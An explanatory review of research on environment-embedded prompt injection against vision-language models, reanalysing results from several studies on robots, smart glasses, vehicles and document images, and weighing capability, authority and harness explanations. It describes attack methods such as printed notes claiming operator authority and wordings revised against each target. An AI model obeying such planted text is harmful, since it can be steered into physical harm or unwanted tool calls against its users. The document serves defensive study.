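# How visual sensitivity and interaction with surroundings affect vision-language models' vulnerability to instructions placed in the environment

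## How text in a scene can become a command

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text as input and produces text, such as an answer or a plan of action. Engineers use VLMs to control robots, drones, vehicles and computers. The software around the model, called the harness, supplies it with camera frames or screenshots, turns its written plan into movements or mouse clicks, and sets which actions it may take. Because the model receives images of its surroundings along with the user's request, it may also receive text telling it to do something the user never asked for. An *environment-embedded instruction* is text or a symbol of this kind on a wall, a sign or a web page.

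Models differ widely in how often they follow instructions placed in a scene. In *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) photographed printed notes on a table where a robot arm was to sort fruit and vegetables, then gave the same photographs and commands to three models. Qwen3-VL-32B produced the plan that the note called for in 5.0% of trials, GPT-4o in 27.0%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 29.4%. The share of trials in which the agent does what the attacker wanted is called the attack success rate (ASR), though each study defines the attacker's goal in its own way. Developers have since replaced several of the models in this literature, so a rate measured on GPT-4o may not hold for its successors.

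In *The Shawshank Redemption of Embodied AI*, Li, Kang and colleagues (2025) found similar gaps among six models on their own benchmark and raised the question of what explains them. They left for future work how a model's "sensitivity to visual cues and environmental interactions" influences its vulnerability, and defined neither property.

Visual sensitivity is how strongly a model's output depends on its visual input. It has three parts. *Legibility* is how accurately the model can transcribe text in the scene. *Image reliance* is how much weight it gives to the image when the image conflicts with the text prompt. *Response to appearance* is how much colour, size, contrast or placement changes its behaviour once it can read the text. Environmental interaction covers how many views an agent takes, whether it moves or zooms to look, what it keeps in memory and what actions it can take.

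### Image and prompt in one sequence

Most VLMs have three components, and Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, give an unusually clear view of them because they bolted together parts that other people had trained separately. An image encoder divides the picture into small patches and turns each into a list of numbers. A projector converts each of those lists into the format in which the language model represents words. The language model then receives the converted patches and the words of the prompt as a single sequence. For an image *x*, a question *q* and an answer *a*:

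$$p(a \mid x, q) = f([P(E(x));\ \mathrm{emb}(q)])$$

Here *E* is the encoder, *P* is the projector, emb is the language model's table of word representations, and *f* is the language model. The square brackets join the two lists end to end. The language model processes the patches "exactly as if they were token embeddings". A token is a word or word fragment, the usual unit of input for a language model.

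Their experimental system uses a projector of 50 million parameters to connect an encoder of about 400 million to GLM-5.2, a language model of 743 billion. They trained only the projector, whereas developers of most current VLMs train the encoder and the language model together. The three-part layout is still common. A survey, *Towards Efficient Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), presents it as standard, and the open model in *LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* (2025) uses it, with an encoder that its developers built partly to improve the reading of text in images.

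Inside the language model, a mechanism called attention lets each position in the sequence draw on every earlier position. In the arrangement that *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes, the image tokens come first, so every word of the user's request and of the answer can draw on the sign in the picture. Image and text tokens also grow more alike as they pass through the model. Lee and colleagues compared the average image token with the average text token by cosine similarity, which is 0 for unrelated directions and 1 for identical ones. The similarity rose from 0.02 where the tokens enter the language model to 0.46 by layer 12 and 0.91 near the end of the model's 78 layers.

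That last figure is an average, which can hide a lot of variation, and a high cosine does not prove that the model cannot tell which tokens came from the picture. Even if it can do so perfectly, the fact that words came through the camera does not establish who wrote them. A highway authority's warning, a shopping list that the user holds up to the lens and a note that a stranger taped to a door all arrive as pixels, and nothing in the sequence reliably marks who wrote each one.

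Ordinary, useful tasks can also arrive as text in an image. In one stage of training, Lee and colleagues rendered 16,384 mathematics problems as images and prompted the model only to solve the problem in the picture. The system could earn its full reward only by reading the problem from the image. They kept the language model frozen throughout, so this run could not have taught it anything new about whose instructions to follow. Still, a developer who wants a model to complete a worksheet from a photograph needs it to sometimes take its task from text in the scene.

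### Prompt injection and the attacker's reach

The general name for this weakness is prompt injection, a term from 2022. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, discusses it in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written in December 2025. He explains that it arises when developers combine their own instructions with untrusted content in one prompt, then treat the output as though a firm boundary had separated the two. In his example, a recruiter asks a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in the CV instructing the model to approve it, and the model may treat that line as an order.

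The US standards institute, NIST (2025), distinguishes two forms of prompt injection. In *direct* prompt injection, the attacker is the system's main user and types instructions that compete with higher-trust ones, such as the application designer's standing instructions (the system prompt). In *indirect* prompt injection, the attacker alters a resource, such as a document or web page, that the model will take in while working for someone else. The CV is an example of indirect injection, and so is an environment-embedded instruction, where the altered resource is the scene.

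NIST compares prompt injection to SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. David C thinks the comparison is dangerous because SQL injection can be properly fixed. Programmers can pass a value to a database so that it never runs as a command, whatever it contains. A language model has no such separation between data and commands; it only predicts the next token from all the tokens so far. He concludes that developers may never fully remove prompt injection and should plan for what happens when it succeeds. His argument concerns text prompts, but a VLM processes images and text in a single sequence, so there is no obvious reason to expect images to be safer.

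Studies of physical scenes assume broadly the same attacker, who can change what the camera sees but cannot rewrite the user's request, edit the system prompt or alter the model's weights, the numbers set by training. In the Shawshank study, Li and colleagues also assume that the attacker cannot speak to the agent or touch it, and can only write, stick or project text onto surfaces. They count an attack as successful if the agent commits a harmful act or stops doing its legitimate job.

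The studies differ in what they assume the attacker knows. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz et al., 2025), which presents an attack on drones and vehicles, allows the attacker to read the system prompt and test attempts on the model remotely. *Devil in the Lens* (Li, Wang et al., 2026), a study of smart glasses, assumes the attacker knows the type of place but not what the wearer will ask there, and has to guess from the questions people usually ask near a staircase or an exit. An attacker who can test beforehand should do better, so a higher success rate in one paper than in another may reflect a better-informed attacker rather than a more vulnerable model.

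### Why an agent cannot ignore every sign

One remedy is to stop the agent from reading any text in the scene. Samarakoon and colleagues used software to find text in each photograph and paint over it before the image reached the model. None of 5,400 attack trials then succeeded. The masking did not harm the sorting task, but that task, such as putting a plastic banana in a blue basket, required no reading. The researchers warn that masking could impair work with warehouse shelves, kitchen packaging or medicine labels. Some users also depend on the agent to read for them. In scenarios from Li and colleagues, people with impaired vision rely on smart glasses to find an exit or to learn whether the way ahead is safe.

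Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, describe three road scenes in which identically worded signs tell a vehicle to turn right. In the first, the turn takes the vehicle around a roadblock. In the second, the sign belongs to a car park and is irrelevant to the journey. In the third, someone has put the sign there to send the vehicle off a cliff. Because the wording doesn't distinguish these cases, they classify signs by the consequences of following them. An agent should follow a *helpful sign*, even against its user's request if necessary, but not a *misleading sign*. An agent would miss the detour around the roadblock if it ignored all such text, and would drive off the cliff if it followed all of it.

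A model that cannot read will get a perfect score against misleading signs. A low attack success rate (ASR) therefore indicates robustness only if the same model, in the same harness, still responds to helpful signs.

### Four stages between a sign and an act

For an environment-embedded instruction to succeed, four things have to happen in order. The text must appear in a view that reaches the model, the model must read it, the model must include it in its own plan, and the harness must carry the plan out. The third step is *adoption*. Each step presupposes the ones before it, so the probability of success is a product:

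$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{seen}) \times P(\text{read, if seen}) \times P(\text{adopted, if read}) \times P(\text{carried out, if adopted})$$

In a hypothetical example, a sign bearing an instruction comes into an agent's view in 80% of trials. The model reads the sign correctly in 95% of those trials, adopts the instruction in 30% of the cases where it has read it, and carries it out in 70% of the cases where it has adopted it. The overall success rate is 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.16. Perfect reading would raise the success rate only to 0.17, because the model already reads nearly every sign it sees. Halving the adoption rate from 0.3 to 0.15 would halve the success rate to 0.08.

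Changing any factor by a given percentage changes the product by the same percentage, but some factors have more room to increase than others. Reading at 0.95 can rise by only about 5% before reaching 1, while adoption at 0.3 could more than triple. For a small sign across a dark warehouse, reading might be at 0.2 and have more room to increase than adoption.

The two properties in the Shawshank question enter at different points:

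| Stage | Visual sensitivity | Environmental interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Seen | None directly | Number of views; movement |
| Read | Legibility | Zooming or moving closer |
| Adopted | Image reliance; response to appearance | Memory of earlier views |
| Carried out | None directly | Permitted actions; whether later views lead the agent to change course |

Some physical conditions affect more than one row. Li and colleagues list distance, viewing angle, lighting and the camera among the factors that determine whether an attack on smart glasses works, and these affect both whether the text is in view and whether it is readable. Colour is harder to assign to a row. Burbano and colleagues show a driving agent, running on GPT-4o, that stopped for pedestrians despite a sign telling it to proceed, but drove on when the same word appeared in different colours. The new colours may have made the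 word easier to read, or the model may have read it both times and given it more weight the second time. Only the latter is a response to appearance in the strict sense, and telling the two apart requires a separate transcription test on each version of the sign.

Memory is in the adoption row because an agent, as NIST describes it, feeds the results of each step back into the model's input for the next. A notice that had no effect when the camera first passed it may still be in that input several steps later, when the plan reaches a point where the notice seems to apply.

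Many studies don't test the final stage. Samarakoon and colleagues scored a written plan for a single still photograph, and no robot arm carried it out, so their ASR covers only the first three factors. Measuring the fourth requires a *closed loop*, a test in which the agent's action changes what it sees next, so that a bad plan can fail or the agent can notice the hazard and correct itself.

Their data do allow a rough version of the sum for real models. Each model gave a short reason for its plan, and the researchers used keywords to sort these reasons into three groups: those that mentioned the note and followed it, those that mentioned it and rejected it, and those that left it out. Of the 1,105 successful attacks, 99.9% came with a reason that mentioned the note. Among the failed attacks, the model explicitly rejected the note in 11.2% of cases for GPT-4o, 29.6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash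 and 20.2% for Qwen3-VL-32B. Combining these shares with the success rates gives the following approximate values (the arithmetic is not in the paper):

| Model | Mentioned the note | Followed it, if mentioned | Product (ASR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35% | 77% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 58% | 29% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 24% | 21% | 5% |

GPT-4o and Gemini have almost the same attack success rate, but Gemini both mentioned the note and rejected it more often. Qwen's rate is low partly because it mentioned the note less often, but more because it followed the note less often after mentioning it. Samarakoon and colleagues instead attribute Qwen's robustness to reduced attention to text in the scene. They also state that it complied every time it mentioned a note, which is hard to reconcile with their own count of explicit rejections.

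Their interpretation could still be partly right, because a model asked for a brief reason may have read the note without mentioning it. If Qwen failed to read most of the notes it didn't mention, while GPT-4o read most of the ones it didn't mention, then reading would explain much of the gap. Asking each model to transcribe the notes in the same photographs would have helped test this.

Filling in the formula with rates from separate experiments can also give the wrong answer. Suppose half the scenes have a large sign, which the model always reads and adopts half the time. The other half have a small sign, which it reads in 20% of trials and adopts in 10% of those. The true success rate is 26%, but multiplying the average reading rate (60%) by the average adoption rate (30%) gives 18%. The adoption rate in the formula has to be pooled across all the trials in which the model read the sign,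 which here gives 43%.

### Three explanations of why models differ

The *capability explanation* holds that models become more vulnerable as they get better at reading and planning. An attack fails if the model cannot read the sign or cannot plan the harmful action, so improving either skill makes an agent more useful but also removes an obstacle to attacks. Chang and colleagues tested seven models and concluded that as perception improves, models respond more to both helpful and misleading signs. Li and colleagues suggest that weak planning may explain why the Shawshank attacks succeeded less often on GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek-VL2, which could adopt an instruction but not complete it.

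If this is right, models that transcribe text more accurately and do better on ordinary tasks should have higher attack success rates, and blurring the sign should lower those rates. The gap between two models should mostly close when we count only the trials in which both read the sign and both could have performed the action if their user had asked for it.

Most of the models that Chang and colleagues tested detected text laid over an image more than 80% of the time. If two models both detect text that often and are otherwise equal, differences in reading can make their success rates differ by a factor of at most 1.25. In the fruit-sorting trials, the success rates for GPT-4o and Qwen3-VL-32B differed by a factor of 5.4. The two studies used different images, so the comparison is only a guide to scale. It suggests that when text is clear and close, the capability explanation has to rely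 on planning, or on some broader skill at connecting a sign to the task. The explanation can rely on reading when text is small, distant or badly lit.

On the *authority explanation*, vulnerability depends mainly on adoption, and so on whether training taught the model whose instructions to follow. Two models might transcribe a note equally well, but one might treat it as an order and the other as part of the scene. Developers can train for this distinction. David C lists training models to prioritize instructions over anything in the data that looks like one among current lines of research. Chang and colleagues offer a similar hypothesis for GPT-4o, which often followed helpful signs but rejected unsafe ones in their tests. They suggest that a more robust stage of safety training on images and text together explains this behavior, but they had no access to that training and did not test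 the idea.

Stronger support comes from the fruit-sorting study, in which Samarakoon and colleagues printed all their notes the same way and put them in the same spot. Notes that read as generic labels never succeeded against any of the three models. Notes that claimed to come from a system, an operator or a safety authority succeeded in 57% to 80% of trials on GPT-4o and Gemini, depending on how the user's command was phrased, and in 6% to 13% on Qwen. Visual ability cannot easily explain this difference between notes. However, most of the generic labels, unlike the other notes, gave no order that contradicted the user, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of claimed authority.

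The authority explanation predicts that models that read scene text equally well will still differ widely in ASR, and that the differences will follow their training. Training a model on whose instructions count should make it follow misleading signs less often, without changing how well it transcribes text or how often it responds to helpful signs. If its response to helpful signs fell by the same amount, the training would have taught it to disregard scenes in general. That would be a change in image reliance, and the model would be of little help to a driver approaching a roadblock.

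According to the *system explanation*, the harness, the number of views and the permitted actions matter most because the model only proposes actions, so asking which model is vulnerable is largely the wrong question. If software caps a robot's speed near people, the robot will stay within the cap regardless of what its planner has read on a wall. David C would also put most of the effort into fixed safeguards outside the language model that limit what the system can do. He relays a rule that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. Under this rule, a delivery robot could read a stranger's notice but act on it only in ways that a stranger is allowed to direct.

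More views give an agent more chances to see a sign clearly. If a single view shows the sign clearly with probability *p*, then *n* independent views show it clearly at least once with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With *p* at 0.2, ten views raise the chance to 89%. The real rise will be slower for successive frames along one corridor, which are far from independent. Extra views also give the agent more evidence against which to check a false notice, so whether they increase or reduce its vulnerability overall has to be measured.

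Chang and colleagues provide the most striking evidence for this explanation. By itself, Gemini 2.5 Pro followed misleading signs in 5.5% of cases. Adding a component that extracts any instructions visible in the scene raised the rate to 36.0% for the same model. When they also added a component that judges whether the user's request or the sign should prevail, the rate fell to 0.7%, and the model followed helpful signs in every case. If the system explanation is right, one model should generally vary more between harnesses than different models vary within one harness, and a ranking of models from one harness may not hold in another.

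All three explanations can be partly right, since they mainly affect different factors of the same product. Capability affects reading and some of execution, authority affects adoption, and the system affects what comes into view and what the agent is allowed to do. These roles overlap. The component that raised Gemini's rate to 36.0% is part of the harness, but it probably worked by changing what the model noticed or how much weight the model gave it.

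Correlating reading ability with attack success across models can mislead, because newer models tend to read better and their developers have also had more time to train them on whose instructions to follow. For example, an older model might read 60% of signs and adopt the instructions on 30% of those it reads, while its successor reads 95% and adopts 10%. If the sign is in view in 80% of trials and execution succeeds 70% of the time, as before, the attack's success rate falls from 10% to 5%. Better reading alone would have raised it to 16%, but the drop in adoption more than offsets that increase, so a simple comparison would wrongly suggest that better reading makes models safer.

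## Comparisons of different models under the same attack

Li and colleagues ranked models in the Shawshank study of November 2025. If one stable property of a model determines how easily a sign can hijack it, such rankings should follow the order of that property and stay roughly the same from one attack to the next.

### The Shawshank benchmark

The scenes come from AI2-THOR, a simulator of household rooms. Software moved a virtual agent to random points in kitchens, living rooms, bedrooms and bathrooms, discarded views that showed too few objects, and kept 544 scenes. GPT-4o then wrote instructions to fit the scenes. The 1,632 benign instructions range from switching on a desk lamp to making tea and putting it on the dining table. Nearly three-quarters of the 3,957 malicious instructions involve breaking something or hurting a living creature. The rest involve invading someone's privacy,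 damaging the robot or wasting resources.

In the main experiment, software reworded each malicious instruction to make it more effective and superimposed it on the image. Each model then produced a plan of action, and GPT-4o judged whether the attack had succeeded. A second experiment tested denial-of-service attacks, in which text in the scene was meant to make the model fail at a benign task from its user. The measure was planning success, the share of these tasks that the model planned successfully.

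| Model | ASR, main experiment | Planning success, undisturbed | Planning success, under attack | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.14 | 77% |
| GPT-4o | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 75% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 52% |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 17% |
| GLM-4.5 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 26% |
| Claude 3.5 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 36% |

The 75% for GPT-4o corrects the paper's figure of 56.6%, since a fall from 0.53 to 0.13 is 75%. The mistake is probably in the percentage, because the rates for simple, medium and complex tasks under attack do average 0.13. GPT-4o and Qwen3-VL are about equally resistant to denial of service by the corrected figure, although the published one makes GPT-4o look much more resistant.

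The drops are hard to compare across models. Under attack, all six models scored between 0.10 and 0.17, so the size of each drop depends almost entirely on where the model started. DeepSeek-VL2 lost only 17% of its planning success because its score was already low before the attack, so the small drop doesn't show that it is a robust planner.

Li and colleagues compared four locations for the text. The attack success rate was 0.74 for text on walls and 0.75 for text on the ground, on tables or over the camera's own view. These figures match Qwen3-VL's overall rate, so they probably describe that model alone. The researchers take the similar rates as a sign that their software suggests good locations. The rates are weak evidence that placement doesn't matter, because the software chose locations partly for visibility and the researchers checked that the text was readable. A separate text-recognition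 model could read 90% to 94% of the text in each location. Less visible text, such as a notice half hidden behind a sofa, might have succeeded less often. The instruction counts for the four locations add up to 4,781 rather than 3,957, so some instructions probably appear under more than one location.

### Vulnerability or competence

The models that plan best when nobody interferes also tend to be the ones that the attack hijacks most often. Across the six models, the correlation between ASR and undisturbed planning success is *r* = 0.84, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. (This arithmetic, like the rest in this part, is not in the paper.) Six models are very few, so the uncertainty is large. The usual way to estimate it is to convert *r* to a quantity *z* that has a roughly normal distribution:

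$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r} = 1.22, \qquad z \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}} = 1.22 \pm 1.13$$

Converting the two ends back gives a 95% interval from about 0.09 to 0.98, so the true correlation could be anywhere from very weak to almost perfect. The estimate also depends heavily on Qwen3-VL and GPT-4o, which rank highest on both measures. Among the other four models, the correlation is only 0.33.

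Testing more models would narrow the interval but would not explain the correlation. Suppose two models both adopt 80% of the harmful instructions in a scene, but one can plan 90% of the actions involved and the other 30%. Their attack success rates will be 72% and 24%, and the difference comes entirely from their ability to plan.

The same correlation could also arise through adoption. A model trained to follow instructions readily may, for that reason, both do well on benign tasks and obey instructions written on a wall. A very cautious model might refuse some benign tasks along with the harmful ones, which would lower both its planning success and its ASR. These cases would call for different remedies.

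Comparing models with similar planning skill is more informative. On simple benign tasks, Gemini 2.0, GLM-4.5 and Claude 3.5 had planning success rates of 0.44, 0.42 and 0.43. Their attack success rates were 0.56, 0.30 and 0.21. Ordinary planning skill, at least as this benchmark measures it, cannot explain why the attack worked more than twice as often on Gemini as on Claude. GLM-4.5 also planned simple tasks about as well as Gemini, which casts doubt on Li and colleagues' suggestion that it fell for attacks but planned too poorly to complete them. The suggestion fits DeepSeek-VL2 better, since its planning success rate was only 0.16.

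### An order with no competing order

In the main Shawshank experiment, the user made no request, so the text in the scene was the only instruction. The results therefore cannot show whether a model would follow a stranger's sign over its user's request. The denial-of-service experiment did include a user's task, but its results depend heavily on each model's starting level.

Every instruction in the main experiment was also harmful, so a model might score well because it disregards text in its surroundings or because it refuses harmful requests from any source. Li and colleagues made one comparison that bears on this, apparently using Qwen3-VL again. When they typed the original malicious instructions directly to the model, 29% succeeded, compared with 57% when they put the same instructions in the scene. The model's refusal training may have covered typed requests more thoroughly than pictured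 ones.

This test comes close to measuring sensitivity to visual input, because the words stay the same and only their form changes, from typed text to an image. Running it on all six models would have shown whether those with the biggest gap between typed and pictured requests were also the most vulnerable. Without those results, we can't tell how much of Claude's low score comes from a general reluctance to do harm.

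The way the researchers wrote the attacks may also have raised the ASR more on some models than on others. Their software tested each draft on a stand-in model, Qwen-VL, and revised it for up to ten rounds. This tuned the wording to a Qwen model, and another Qwen model, Qwen3-VL, then had the highest ASR. Without the tuning, Qwen3-VL's ASR was 0.57 instead of 0.75, and 0.57 is about what the tuned text achieved on GPT-4o and Gemini. The tuning may explain some of Qwen3-VL's lead, but how much is unclear because GPT-4o and Gemini might also have scored lower on untuned text.

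Finally, the benchmark provides little evidence of how well the tested models can read the instructions. Its legibility check used DeepSeek-OCR, a model built to transcribe text, which read 91.4% of the instructions correctly. This shows that the text was clear enough for some model to read, but not how often Claude 3.5 or GLM-4.5 read it. The reading stage of the four-stage formula requires a rate for each model under test.

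### Twelve models behind a pair of smart glasses

*Devil in the Lens*, the July 2026 study of smart glasses, is by a different group also cited as Li and colleagues. It has two advantages over Shawshank for comparing models. The wearer always asks a question, so the sign competes with a user's request, and the twelve models include smaller and larger versions from the same developers.

The researchers tested six scenarios. In three, the text was meant to make the model refuse to describe the scene, give the wrong direction to an exit, or overlook a hazard such as stairs. In the other three, it was meant to draw out offensive language, a negative description of a person, or a slanted account of an event. The digital test used 600 images with the text placed below the picture. For the physical test, the researchers printed the text, put it up in indoor spaces, and took more than 200 photographs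 with Meta smart glasses.

They conclude from both tests that larger models are generally more susceptible. Averaging the physical results over the six scenarios (the averages are not in the paper) supports this within each family:

| Family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 7B: 7% | 72B: 38% |
| Qwen3-VL | 30B: 35% | 235B: 67% |
| GPT-4o | mini: 11% | full version: 28% |
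| Claude | Haiku 4.5: 7% | Sonnet 4: 15% |
| Llama | 3.2 11B: 7% | 4 Scout: 26% |

The B stands for billions of parameters. Only the Qwen rows compare two models of published size from the same generation. The two Llama models are a generation apart. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the sizes of their models, so "larger" in those rows means the more capable product.

The pattern is weaker in individual scenarios. In 30 comparisons across the five pairs, the larger model had a higher ASR in 18, a lower ASR in four, and the same ASR in eight, mostly because both rates were zero. GPT-4o mini gave the wrong exit direction in 27% of cases, while GPT-4o never did. Most of the rates are multiples of 1/26, so each seems to be based on 26 photographs, and a single photograph can account for a gap of four percentage points.

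Gemini 3 Flash was not uniformly harder to fool than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, although the average attack success rate fell from 52% to 36%. The rate for refusing to describe the scene fell from 100% to 4%, but the rate for wrong directions rose from 23% to 54%. An average may therefore reveal little about a model's vulnerability.

The paper's figures for its worst case are also inconsistent. The abstract gives a peak success rate of 60% in real settings, but the detailed results show three models reaching 100% in at least one physical scenario, including Qwen3-VL-235B, which did so in three.

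The scoring may also affect the ranking. In the navigation scenario, the attack counts as successful only if the model gives the wrong direction without attributing it to the text in the scene. The response "a sign here says the exit is on the right" therefore counts as a failed attack, even though it passes on the false information. This choice is defensible because the wearer can then judge the sign for themselves, but it means that a model can have a lower ASR because it tends to cite its sources.

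#### Distance, light and angle

The physical tests varied the glasses' distance from the sign, the lighting and the viewing angle. Distance had the largest effect. Between 1 metre and 2.5 metres, the success rate fell from 67% to 29% for Qwen3-VL-235B and from 26% to zero for GPT-4o. Dim light and a 45-degree viewing angle had smaller effects. Qwen3-VL-235B's rate fell from 55% in bright light to 48% in dim light, and from 61% when viewed from the front to 52% at 45 degrees. Li and colleagues also report that signs in the upper part of the scene generally worked better, but each photograph changes those rates by about seven points, so one or two photographs could account for many of the differences.

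The models' ranking by vulnerability can change with distance. At 1 metre, Qwen3-VL-235B was clearly more vulnerable than Gemini 2.5 Flash (67% against 50%). At 2.5 metres, both were at 29%, and Gemini 3 Flash was marginally higher.

These results also allow a rough test of *why* larger models are more vulnerable. One possibility is that they are better at reading small or distant text. If so, the gap between a small and a large model should be widest when the sign is far away and should narrow as the camera approaches, because at close range both can read it. The results show the opposite:

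| Pair | Gap at 1 m | Gap at 2.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7B and 72B | 19 points | 10 points |
| Qwen3-VL, 30B and 235B | 38 points | 12 points |
| GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o | 14 points | −5 points |

This suggests that the larger models differ mainly in how they respond to a sign once they have read it. The researchers did not report how often each model could transcribe the sign at each distance, so this is not proof. A small model might misread even a page of large print at arm's length. But the result counts against the simplest version of the capability explanation, in which better vision alone makes a model easier to hijack.

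### Model size as a predictor

Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Typographic Visual Prompts Injection Threats in Cross-Modality Generation Models*, tested more sizes within each family. They asked simple questions about 2,000 photographs, such as what object a picture shows or what colour something is. Each photograph carried a printed sentence telling the model to answer with a particular word instead. The attack counted as successful only if the model answered with exactly that word. The table below shows averages over the six target words they used, which again are not in the paper.

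| Family | Smallest | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 | 7B: 0% | 13B and 34B: 0% | 72B: 70% |
| InternVL 2.5 | 8B: under 1% | 38B: 13% | 78B: 3% |
| Ovis2 | 8B: 17% | 16B: 43% | 34B: 16% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 7B: under 1% | not tested | 72B: 87% |

Vulnerability rises with model size in LLaVA and Qwen, but in InternVL and Ovis it rises and then falls, and the largest Ovis model is about as vulnerable as the smallest. Cheng and colleagues therefore describe the relationship as complex rather than linear.

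Models of similar size from different families differ just as much. Three of the models have between 72 and 78 billion parameters, and their rates are 87%, 70% and 3%, so parameter count alone does not predict how often a sign will control a model. Parameter count is also rarely the only difference between models in the same family. A developer may build the small and large versions on different language models, or train them on different data.

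The smallest models could see the printed sentence, even though they obeyed it at near-zero rates. When Cheng and colleagues asked the models to transcribe it, the smaller ones did so at high rates.

*Typographic Attack Against VLM-based AI-generated Image Detection* (2026) provides more recent evidence of the same pattern. The attack uses text in a picture to sway a model's verdict on whether the picture is real. Among the 4B, 9B and 27B sizes of Qwen3.5, either the 9B or the 27B model had the highest attack success rate in seven of ten settings. Most of the increase came between 4B and 9B, with no consistent difference between 9B and 27B. Without an attack, the 4B model recognised 50% of the fake images and the 27B model 88%, so size and competence rose together here as well.

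The studies suggest that very small models are often too limited to be hijacked in this way, and that larger models lose this accidental protection. Above a certain size, which varies by model family, other factors determine whether the attack succeeds. Size therefore predicts vulnerability fairly well when a small model is compared with a large one. For example, the 7B and 72B versions of Qwen2.5-VL differ in the same direction in both the smart-glasses tests and Cheng and colleagues' experiment. Size is a poor predictor among large models, which developers are likely to use for difficult tasks.

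#### Telling the model to ignore the text

Cheng and colleagues also tried a simple defence, adding a phrase to the user's question that told the model to ignore any text in the image. They conclude that attack success rates remained high, which was true for some models. The average rate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell only from 48% to 30%, but the rate for Qwen2.5-VL-72B fell from 87% to 28%, and for LLaVA-1.6-72B from 70% to 19%.

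The phrase worked very well on other models. GPT-4o dropped from 31% to 3%, and all three Ovis models fell to almost zero, including the one that had started at 43%. The defence therefore failed only on some models, and its effectiveness had little to do with how vulnerable a model was at the start. For example, Claude started well below Qwen2.5-VL-72B but ended slightly above it.

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet differ much more in how they respond to a user's explicit order to disregard the sign than in their original attack rates. If a model reads the sign and still follows it after such an order, the problem is in adoption, because better or worse vision would not explain why the order had so little effect.

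### How the order changes with the attack

Several models did badly in one study but not in others, which suggests that vulnerability is not a stable trait.

In Shawshank, the attack succeeded on GPT-4o nearly three times as often as on Claude 3.5. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more vulnerable than GPT-4o, at 48% against 31%. The content of the signs probably explains much of this difference. Shawshank's signs carry instructions to cause physical harm, while Cheng and colleagues' signs carry instructions to answer with a single word, usually a fairly innocuous one. Content also affected GPT-4o's results within their experiment. When the sign dictated the answer "unknown", GPT-4o gave it in 77% of trials, but when a sign of the same form dictated "suicide", it did so in only 0.5%. Rankings based on harmful signs therefore partly reflect how strongly each model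 avoids harmful content.

Qwen3-VL was the most vulnerable model in Shawshank, but in the fruit-sorting trials by Samarakoon and colleagues, Qwen3-VL-32B was by far the most robust of three models, with an attack success rate of 5.0%. The two studies used different versions of Qwen3-VL, and only the fruit-sorting trials gave the robot a user's command that the note had to overcome. The phrasing of that command could change which model was more vulnerable, even with identical photographs. GPT-4o was more vulnerable than Gemini 2.5 Flash when the user named both the item and the basket (30.0% against 25.7%), but less vulnerable when the user stated a general sorting rule (31.8% against 41.2%). One of the twenty notes worked every time on Gemini under two of the three commands and never worked on GPT-4o or Qwen.

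The attacker's effort matters even more. *Repeat-After-Me* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 100 document images, each paired with a user's question about the document. Text on the image tried to make the model call a software tool that the user had not asked for. An attack counted as successful only if the model made exactly the call the attacker wanted. The table compares a plain instruction, wordings reused from earlier successful attacks, and text that the attacker could revise repeatedly after seeing the target's responses.

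| Model | Plain instruction | Reused wordings | Revised for each target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 6% | 47% |
| GPT-5.5 | 9% | 6% | 47% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18% | 75% | 85% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 1% | 51% | 85% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 24% | 85% | 96% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0% | 82% | 100% |

With the plain instruction, Qwen3-VL-32B ties with Claude Opus 4.7 as the safest of the six models. Against the strongest attack, it is the most vulnerable, and the attack succeeds every time. The same model resisted nearly all the notes on the fruit-sorting table. Samarakoon and colleagues warned that its robustness might be brittle, but they expected more eye-catching signs to break it, whereas in these trials a change in wording was enough.

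The result also helps to separate reading an instruction from acting on it. All the attacks used text on the same kind of document image, and the user's questions depended on reading such documents. The model's ability to read the text is therefore unlikely to have gone from useless to perfect between the first column and the last. The wording mostly changed whether the model acted on text it could already read.

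Chen and colleagues suggest that models may treat text in an image as data because developers have trained them less on following instructions that arrive that way. This can be consistent with Shawshank's finding that a harmful instruction was more effective when placed in the scene than when typed. Limited training on instructions in images could make a model less likely to abandon its user's task to follow a sign, but also worse at refusing a harmful request when the sign is its only source of instructions. Which effect dominates would depend on whether the user has asked for anything.

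A single ranking can show that models differ under one attack, but not that the difference comes from a lasting property of the models. Comparisons that change only one thing are more useful, such as presenting the same sentence as typed text and as an image, or the same photograph with and without an instruction to ignore any text in it.

### Newer models

GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are among the newest models with comparable results on instructions in images. Some comparisons that include newer models cover software agents that encounter hostile instructions in the data they handle, so they are only indirect evidence of how models respond to signs in a physical scene.

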